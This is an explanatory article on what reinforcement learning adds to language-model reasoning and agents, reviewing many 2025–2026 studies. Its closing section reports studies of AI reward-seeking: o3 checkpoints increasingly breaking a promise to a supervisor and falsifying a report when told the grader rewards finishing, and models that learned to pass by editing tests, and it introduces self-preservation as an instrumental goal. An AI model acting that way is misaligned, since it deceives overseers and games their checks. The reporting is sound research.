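R1-Zero made only about 26 attempts at each training problem, based on DeepSeek's count of its passes through the data. With that many attempts, it would probably have solved a problem at least once if its success rate was 5%, but would have had less than a 3% chance if the rate was 0.1%. A typical RL run can therefore learn directly only from problems that the model already solves at least once every few dozen attempts, which is why such runs can be short. Yue and colleagues tested only single responses, and they suggest that RL might discover more new behavior when a model interacts with its environment over many turns.

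Reaching a rare solution can still take much less compute than the table suggests, because training on easier problems can raise a model's chances on a harder one before it has ever solved it. The test questions that the ProRL model newly solved are a small-scale example, if they weren't among its training problems.

Demonstrations can have an even larger effect on tasks with many steps. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified learner that receives a reward only when every decision in a sequence is correct. Early rewards are rare, so the learner improves very slowly at first, then rapidly. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations beforehand shortened the slow phase, both in this learner and in a billion-parameter language model learning grade-school mathematics.

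A learner that guesses on a task requiring 20 correct yes-or-no decisions succeeds about once in a million attempts. If demonstrations raise its accuracy on each decision from 50% to 80%, it succeeds about once in 87. So a solution can be extremely rare even when the model is only mediocre at each step, and a little fine-tuning can then make it common enough for RL. If the solution is rare because it needs one idea that the model almost never produces, better accuracy on the other steps will help much less, and someone may have to supply the idea.

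## The smallest changes that reproduce the gain

If RL mostly makes a model choose solutions that it can already find, a much smaller intervention might have nearly the same effect. Several teams have tested this by shrinking one ingredient of RL at a time, such as the number of training problems or the number of parameters that change. Others skipped training and altered the model's outputs or internal activity directly. A simple way to compare the results is the share of the full RL gain that the small change recovers:

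(score after the small change − score before) / (score after full RL − score before)

### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for mathematics, on a single problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after RL on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with the larger set, so one problem produced 99% of the gain.

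The model can't have learned much mathematics from that problem. Another problem, which worked almost as well, is to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The base model was already likely to get every step right except the last, which is to take the cube root of 2,048. The answer in the dataset, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The base model gave that answer in 6% of its attempts, often enough for RL to reinforce it, and gave the more accurate 12.7 in 58%.

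Within 100 steps the model solved its one training problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. The team sampled the problem 1,024 times per step, or about 2 million attempts over 2,000 steps. Training R1-Zero, a far larger model, took 5.3 million attempts.

Wang and colleagues found that learning to format answers properly explained much of the gain from the full training set, and may have accounted for most of the gain from some training problems. When they dropped the reward and trained the model only to vary its outputs more, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, or 73% of the full gain.

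Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, extended the experiment to other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, on one mathematics problem at a time and tested it on subjects including physics, biology and engineering. The best problem they tried from an existing dataset raised the average score from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on a set of about 8,000 problems raised it to 19.5%, and training on another set of 1,389 raised it to 25.0%.

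Putting one worked example in the prompt, with no training, raised the average to 19.4%, which is 57% of the gain from RL on the best training problem. In biology, the prompt alone raised the score from 5.1% to as much as 40.3%. The model could evidently answer many of the biology questions already, but not in a form the test could grade. In mathematics, however, a prompt with the best training problem raised the score only from 20.4% to 22.3%, while RL on that problem raised it to 38.0%.

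### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept a normal set of training problems but degraded the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH500, and RL with correct rewards added 29.1 points.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
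| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 47% |

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards to the limit that GRPO places on each update, which caps the relative change in a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall only to 72% in one update, but it can rise to 100% without reaching the cap. So although a coin toss should push each response up as often as down, the pushes don't cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

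Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses before training and in over 90% afterwards. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If these rates had stayed fixed, the increase in code would have added only about 8 points to the score, so it can't account for the full 21.4-point gain.

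The model may also have been trained on the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, are consistent with this. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

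Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a more basic objection after comparing seven popular RL papers with official evaluations of the same starting models. Most of the papers, including the ones on random rewards and on one training problem, reported starting scores that were too low. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced part of the improvement without any training. (Some of the official scores used worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like.)

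The results also depend heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025) suspected that the effect depended mainly on whether a model was already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and on logic puzzles, using both correct and random rewards.

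| Model | Test | Before | Random reward | Correct reward | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Invented operations | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 56% |

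In the last row, the model must apply new mathematical operations defined in the questions. Llama was already good at these, and neither model could complete the questions from memory. Random rewards still helped, so memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. In the SynLogic rows, a model that started out nearly unable to do the task still learned a lot from correct rewards, but little or nothing from random ones.

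### Thirteen parameters

Even LoRA, a common method that trains only a small add-on, adjusts millions of numbers in a model with billions of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on much further. They changed each weight matrix W as follows:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so changing one can shift large parts of the network at once in a fixed direction.

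In one paper's best-known result, RL raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. The size of the gain depends on the test conditions. In a second evaluation in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% before RL and 91.8% after.

The average over six mathematics tests is a better guide. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL could change 13 parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Changing 13 parameters therefore recovered 66% of the gain from full RL, and changing 196 recovered 87%. The mathematics version of the model gained more from full RL, and changing 196 parameters recovered only 29% of that gain, while changing 392 recovered 70%.

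With so few parameters, SFT reached only 83% on GSM8K, while RL reached 91%. Morris and colleagues think this is because SFT tries to reproduce every detail of a demonstration, including the many that have nothing to do with getting the answer right, while a reward singles out what matters. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

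Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters. The team expects this trend to continue to models with trillions of parameters, but tested it only on much smaller models and only on mathematics.

### Four per cent of the tokens

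Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain in the generated text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers using both the base and RL models, comparing the models' first choices at every token. If the choices agreed, the base model wrote the next token as usual. If they differed, the researchers used the RL model's choice.

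The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery is wide, from 77% to 109%, because there were only 120 problems. On MATH500, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

Four per cent is less sparse than it sounds, because the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed on average. Each borrowed token also affected everything the base model wrote after it. The responses were nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote on its own.

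Every combined response began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. On its own, forcing the base model to begin with this word raised its score to 13.2%, reproducing 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

The rest of the gain was harder to imitate. Rules that inserted "Wait" at likely places lowered the score to 4.5%, although the RL model used the word often. In a sample of successful responses, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2% were opening words and pauses like "Wait". Zhang and colleagues could predict fairly well where the two models would diverge most from the base model's uncertainty alone, but they needed the RL model to determine which token to write there.

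Given 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, but the lead over the RL model is less likely to be. This suggests that RL's useful choices don't require all of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

### A few internal features

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, made their changes inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 12 snapshots of that model taken during RL, to follow each feature through training.

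RL substantially changed only about ten features. The ones it strengthened mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps. The team then added these features to the original model's activations as it generated text, a technique called steering.

| Measure | Original model | With steering | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
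| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Used the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The paper's abstract puts the recovery at around 80%, but on the first measure these figures imply 114%. The sample is small and the confidence intervals for steering and RL overlap, so the two had about the same effect. Both mostly got the model to put its answers where the grader could find them. The model already reached the right answer 27.5% of the time but usually failed to mark it as required.

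This was a short RL run on a small model. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, accuracy counting correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers themselves. Steering could copy the format that RL had taught, but very little of the arithmetic. Du and colleagues found a group of features that the model needed for arithmetic, and removing them from the RL-trained model sharply reduced its accuracy. Adding them to the original model recovered only 6 of about 34 points.

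Worked examples in the prompt gave a similar split. In one of the team's comparisons, the examples recovered 97% of RL's gain on GSM8K but only 36% on the harder MATH500.

### Sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed how they sampled responses from the model, without changing the model itself. They sharpened its distribution by raising probabilities to a power, as in the chess analysis, but used the probabilities of whole responses.

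Sharpening whole responses is different from sharpening one word at a time. Suppose a response can begin with the word A, which leads to one possible response with a probability of 40%, or with B, which leads to three possible responses with a probability of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the first word and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives B a 69% chance. Doing the same with the probabilities of whole responses gives A a 57% chance, because A leads to the most likely response. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, can therefore avoid a first word that is likely overall but leads only to responses that are each less likely.

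There are too many possible responses to list, so the method approximates. It writes a passage, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and randomly keeps either the new version or the old one, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each. Karan and Du reported that this nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on a programming test that the RL training had not targeted. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced their conclusions.

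Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered much less of the gain from RL. On MATH500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%, so power sampling recovered 18% of the gain. For two other models, it recovered 19% and 27%. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement, and more responses ended in repetition or without an answer. Their ordinary sampling already favoured likely tokens, so further sharpening had less to add. But this doesn't affect the gap between power sampling and RL, which was at least 9 points on MATH500 for all three models.

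Power sampling also shifts computation from training to use. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, it generates about 43 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling does for a response of the same length. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting mainly from points where the model was uncertain.

### The size of a change and the cost of finding it

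A change that turns a base model into a good reasoner can be small but still hard to find. In these results, 26 bytes or a few borrowed tokens are enough. But those 26 bytes hold thirteen 16-bit numbers, which have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings.

The table sets the share of the gain that each change recovered beside the work that produced it.

| Small change | Share of the RL gain | What it took |
|---|---|---|
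| One training problem | 99% | Up to about 2 million attempts, after a 500-step run on all the problems to help choose one |
| Random rewards | 74% | 300 steps of RL |
| 13 parameters | 66% | About 205,000 attempts per run, and 21 runs to choose a learning rate |
| 4% of tokens | 90.5% | A full RL run of about 471,000 attempts, and both models running for every token |
| The word "Alright" | 35% | An RL-trained model to copy it from |
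| Steered features | About 100% | An RL run, and a sparse autoencoder trained on its snapshots |
| Power sampling (MATH500) | 18% | No training, but about 43 times as many tokens per response |

Token borrowing and steering depend most directly on RL because both copy something from a model that RL has already trained. They show where the gain lies but can't replace the training that produced it. The 13-parameter run saved memory but still required generating and grading attempts and passing the corrections back through a network of 7.6 billion parameters.

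Finding a small change can sometimes take little compute as well. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced GRPO with a method suited to tuning a few parameters. It tries a set of values, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses all the results so far to choose the next values. With up to eight trained parameters, this took about 30% of GRPO's training compute. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in total, it needed about 2,000 attempts on average to pass the accuracy that GRPO reached after 101,000, when both scored the model's most likely response. However, the target was GRPO's accuracy when training the same few parameters, which can be well below that of full RL.

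Much of the gain also seems to come early. In Zhang and colleagues' training run, the share of correct attempts rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps, or about 51,000 attempts, and then levelled off at just over 50%. Some of this early progress again came from learning the format, since 41% of the first attempts had no valid final answer.

The size of the change matters most to people who want to copy it. Like published demonstrations, the 13 numbers take almost no effort to reuse. But they work only with the model they were trained for, because they shift the network in directions derived from that model's weights.

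## Agents that act over many turns

Most of the evidence that RL brings out existing abilities comes from mathematics problems, which a model answers in a single response. An agent has to act, observe the result and act again, perhaps dozens of times, and one early mistake can ruin the task. Two studies from 2026 concluded that RL lets agents complete tasks they couldn't complete before, although much of the improvement may come from recovering better after mistakes. Neither study started from a true base model.

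### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it can't repair them, then it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, it completes a 50-step task 7.7% of the time. When p is 99%, it does so 61% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half averages 95% per step, and it completes just over half of all 50-step tasks.

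Agents can also repair some mistakes. If an agent fixes a share r of its errors, its effective reliability per step is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If p is 95% and r is 80%, this comes to 99%, so the 50-step task again succeeds 61% of the time. Learning to fix four out of five errors therefore helps as much as making one-fifth as many, if the agent has enough turns for the repairs.

Long tasks also leave RL with fewer successes to reinforce. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each step of a 50-step task right, 72% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. At 90% per step, only 8% would. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes this problem in agents that operate a computer. A single reward after up to 50 steps was too sparse across a range of training settings, and the model learned nothing about the harder tools because it never called them successfully. The researchers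 therefore added a bonus for each new successful tool call that changed something.

### Counting attempts and turns

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) extended pass@k to agents. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each is limited to T turns of interaction. They calculated it with the usual pass@k estimator, from 64 attempts per question at each turn limit. When T is zero, the agent can't use its tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k. Researchers can raise k to see whether the agent can ever solve a problem, and T to see whether more interaction helps.

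Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested on three sets of 100 questions. One set was mathematics without tools. The other two came from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each draw on more than one article, and the model could search ten paragraphs for each question. One HotPotQA set had comparison questions, which need two separate facts, and the other had bridge questions, which need one fact to find the next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first identify the director.

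The team trained one copy of the model with GRPO on 200 other HotPotQA questions, rewarding only correct final answers. This took 16,000 attempts and about 55 hours on one GPU. They fine-tuned another copy on one demonstration for each of the same 200 questions, which took 12 minutes. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved, with up to five turns on the search questions.

| Questions | Attempts | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
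|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 1 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Comparison | 64 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| Bridge | 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt but better with 64, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. It solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and failed to solve one that the starting model did. Zhai and colleagues concluded that RL had expanded what the agent could do on tasks that require linked searches.

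The evidence for this is thin. If training had no real effect and each question solved by only one model was equally likely to be solved by either, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier in the same RL run solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. A model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the five questions that only the trained model solved.

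The results for different turn limits also cast doubt on the idea that RL taught the model to link searches. With only one search allowed, the RL model already led by 71 to 67. With up to five turns, it led by 81 to 77. If it had mainly learned to chain searches, its lead should have grown when it could make more of them. (The high scores with one search also suggest that many bridge questions didn't strictly need two.)

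However, when the team read the attempts at the five newly solved questions, they found failures of combination. The starting model's first search usually found the linking name, but the model then repeated its first question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The RL model more often copied the right name into its next search. Zhai and colleagues describe the overall effect as reweighting, in which RL favours the model's more successful existing strategies.

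The difference between RL and SFT is clearer. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model couldn't, and the SFT model solved only one that the RL model couldn't. But the SFT demonstrations all followed a fixed template, and the model trained on them became repetitive. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, it tried about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. The result is therefore better evidence against using narrow demonstrations than against SFT in general.

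### Better recovery, but not better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the same measure to longer tasks in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, mainly with GRPO, on four kinds of task: crossing a grid with holes (FrozenLake), writing programs with feedback from tests (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL).

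The trained models kept outperforming their starting models as the number of attempts grew, up to 128. The team found the same pattern with two other RL algorithms and on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic test in which agents work at a command line. These results are evidence that RL can extend what an agent achieves within a practical number of attempts, and they are much broader than the evidence from five bridge questions.

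But the advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved within eight attempts, using either a quarter of the turn limit or all of it.

| Task | Full turn limit | Before RL, quarter | After RL, quarter | Before RL, full | After RL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
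| BFCL | 24 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse on all four tasks. The short limit made some FrozenLake and BFCL problems impossible, but an agent can in principle solve any of the programming and database problems with its first submission.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after RL and sampled 16 next actions from each version. They scored FrozenLake moves by their exact value and programming submissions by the number of tests passed. The RL version chose better actions in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones, so its typical step was no better and perhaps slightly worse.

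The RL version recovered from mistakes more often than the model did before RL. The researchers inserted bad moves into FrozenLake games and had a small model damage working code. From these positions, the RL version chose the better action about two thirds of the time. It finished 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% before RL, and 38.5% of the programs, compared with 22.9%.

Those mistakes were artificial, but a smaller test used real ones. In 191 situations where a tool call had just failed, the RL version corrected the error with its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting version.

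If each step is 95% reliable and every correction fully repairs the error, then under the simple formula that difference in correction rates would raise success on a 50-step task from 16% to 23%. With the higher correction rate, the agent would still succeed 17% of the time even if RL lowered the reliability of each step to 94%. An agent can therefore get better at long tasks while its individual steps get slightly worse.

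The weakness under tight turn limits seems to arise because standard training always gave the agent the full number of turns, so it had little reason to avoid mistakes it could fix later. Zhu and colleagues instead varied the limit during training and told the model how many turns remained. With a quarter of the turns, the 8-billion-parameter model then scored 45.5% on programming, up from 31.5% with standard training and above the starting model's 42.8%. Its score with all the turns stayed about the same.

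### What open projects have spent

*DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that Together AI and the Agentica project made by training Qwen3-32B with RL alone on about 4,500 software problems. The model could search and edit files and run commands, and it received a reward only if its final code passed the tests. After 200 training steps, or about 102,000 attempts, it fixed 42.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 23%.

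The run used 64 H100 chips for six days:

64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 GPU-hours

At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for a similar chip, this would cost about $18,000. The training took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours that R1-Zero did, though R1-Zero is a far larger model. The cost estimate leaves out failed experiments and the computers that ran the software projects, which could use more than 1,000 processor cores. The team had tried RL on four versions of the model first fine-tuned on sessions from Claude, and none improved after 100 steps. Training on two other collections of problems also brought little improvement, often because every attempt at a problem failed.

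One of those collections was SWE-Gym, and a later audit suggests that faulty tests were partly to blame. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 55% of the SWE-Gym problems they judged had a test that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a warning in exact words that the problem description didn't include. In a sample of the original problems, 74% of those that their starting model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A success rate of zero can therefore result from a faulty grader, which more RL would not fix.

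*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a newer project, reports lower costs. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on more than 13,000 generated command-line tasks, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. Training typically took one to two days on eight machines with H100 chips, or between 1,500 and 3,100 GPU-hours if each machine had the usual eight chips. Renting isolated environments for the agent to work in would add about $3,150, for a total of roughly $6,000 to $9,000 at the same chip price. Creating the tasks cost extra, but the team published them, so others can reuse them.

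The same method barely changed the score of a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which went from 43.6% to 43.9%, well within the margin of error. Training was also unstable. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps until the team made the environments more reliable, so a budget for this kind of training should cover several runs. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces similar failures to RL too strongly reinforcing the tokens that structure tool calls, and finds that alternating RL with supervised training is more stable.

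Copying an existing agent can take even less compute. Dettmers (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on a private codebase in a couple of GPU-days, matched or exceeded the model that supplied the demonstrations. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) used demonstrations on a larger scale. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions that had passed tests, and the model reached 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 17 points above what DeepSWE achieved from the same model with RL. As with s1, the compute for fine-tuning doesn't include training the model that produced the demonstrations.

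### New combinations or fewer failures

RL may improve agents either by teaching them to combine actions in new ways or by making them reliable enough to complete tasks whose parts they could already do. If an RL-trained agent still outperforms its base model when both get many attempts, that result is consistent with both explanations.

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step of a 200-step task completes the task about once in 29,000 attempts, so its chance of succeeding within 128 attempts is under 0.5%. If training only taught it to repair half of its errors, that chance would rise to 56%. The task would seem to have gone from impossible to feasible, although the agent had learned no new plan. This effect is smaller for mathematics problems with short solutions, which may be why the starting models caught up with the trained models on those problems but not on the longer tasks.

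Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two versions of a model gave to the same behaviour on Terminal-Bench. The starting version gave the RL version's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But for complete successful runs by the RL version, the log-probabilities under the two versions differed by about 228 nats. An average difference of less than five nats per turn would add up to that over 50 turns. The researchers suggest that RL makes a model better at assembling ordinary actions into long sequences. The starting version might still have been able to complete the tasks through different sequences.

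Some evidence suggests that training can lead a model to combine skills in new ways. After Tmax's command-line training, Qwen3.5-9B began using the terminal to help with AIME geometry problems, which it had not done before, and its AIME score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. But it could already write code and do mathematics, and Ivison and colleagues didn't test whether, before the training, it would occasionally have combined the two if given many attempts.

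The evidence is stronger for better recovery than for new ways of combining actions. Better recovery is still a real gain in what an agent can do, since someone who needs a 200-step task done can't make 29,000 attempts and check them all. Pass@k results from mathematics therefore probably understate how much RL can add to an agent.

### The starting models were not pure predictors

Zhai and colleagues call their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a base model, but Alibaba had already trained it to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues use the same term for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are chat and reasoning models. (Alibaba releases the pretrained-only versions separately, with "Base" in their names.) Together AI compares DeepSWE to R1-Zero because both used only RL, but R1-Zero started from a pretrained-only model. DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on, according to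 the model's page, *DeepSWE-Preview*. Like LIMI and Composer, all three projects improved models that could already act as agents to some extent.

As with reasoning, a weaker starting model may need demonstrations before RL. *MENTOR* (2025) recommends a short round of SFT for models that can't reliably produce valid tool calls. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a few demonstrations sped up RL, but RL was still essential for handling new situations.

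*CM2* (2026) comes closer to starting from a predictor. Its researchers took an 8-billion-parameter base model and trained it to use tools over long conversations, with 8,000 examples in the RL stage. The resulting model scored 8 to 12 points higher on three tests than a version trained with SFT. Because that comparison is with a fine-tuned model, it doesn't show what RL alone could do for the base model.

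The Tmax experiments give some idea of how much a weak starting model can limit performance after training. The older Qwen3-8B solved only 1.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Fine-tuning it on 16,500 recorded sessions raised this to 5.3%, and RL then raised it to 6.4%. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of about the same size, solved 20.5% before the team trained it.

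## Whether reward training produces goals

RL makes agents better at recovering from their mistakes. This may mean that they are pursuing an outcome, or that they have learned to repair common errors by habit, much as AlphaGo's network learned good moves without comparing where they led. The best evidence that RL makes a model pursue something comes from a training run of OpenAI's o3, in which the model's behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed would earn reward. There is much less evidence that RL gives models lasting goals, such as staying switched on.

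### What would count as evidence

Goal-directed behaviour changes when the outcome stops being worthwhile, whereas a habit mostly doesn't. Someone who drives the usual route to work on a day off is acting from habit. Evidence of a goal in an AI model would include persistence after setbacks, a switch to other means when something blocks the usual ones, and the same aim in situations unlike the training. Persistence alone is weak evidence, because a model that gets stuck repeating itself also looks persistent.

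Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a set height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. In another task, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still made nearly full use of their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

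*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that its agent's behaviour was partly goal-directed and partly driven by association. The agent handled intermediate goals well, such as fetching a key to open a door, but it was also drawn to objects that merely resembled goals. Neither study compared a base model with an RL-trained version, so we can't tell from them how much of this behaviour came from RL.

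### How o3 came to follow its grader

When the reward is well designed, a model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as a model that does whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers during RL.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each to predict thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed how an AI model responded to those preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

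The team applied this method to saved versions (checkpoints) of o3 from an RL run that trained only for capabilities, not safety. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
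|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. If it had only been following the task in the prompt, its beliefs about the grader shouldn't have mattered. If it had been following its developer, it would have broken the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished, but it broke it less often. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

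The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the run. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, the leadership and an invented EU law, while the balance among those three changed much less. It is therefore unlikely that the late checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, which should have increased the influence of all four. The trend was weaker in some tests than in others.

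RL can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training environments with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Because a single exploit could be a narrow habit, Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the tests.

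When the documents switched which of two ways of writing a Python list the grader supposedly preferred, the original gpt-oss-120b's choices shifted by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the reward-hacking version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned a broader tendency to please the grader.

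This is good evidence that RL can teach an aim that carries over to new situations. It comes mostly from short programming tasks, though, and the o3 result comes from a single run. The method also can't show whether a model treats reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

### Self-preservation and other instrumental goals

An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Many researchers therefore expect capable goal-directed systems to try to keep running and gain resources whatever their final goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. If RL makes models more goal-directed, this behaviour might become more common during training.

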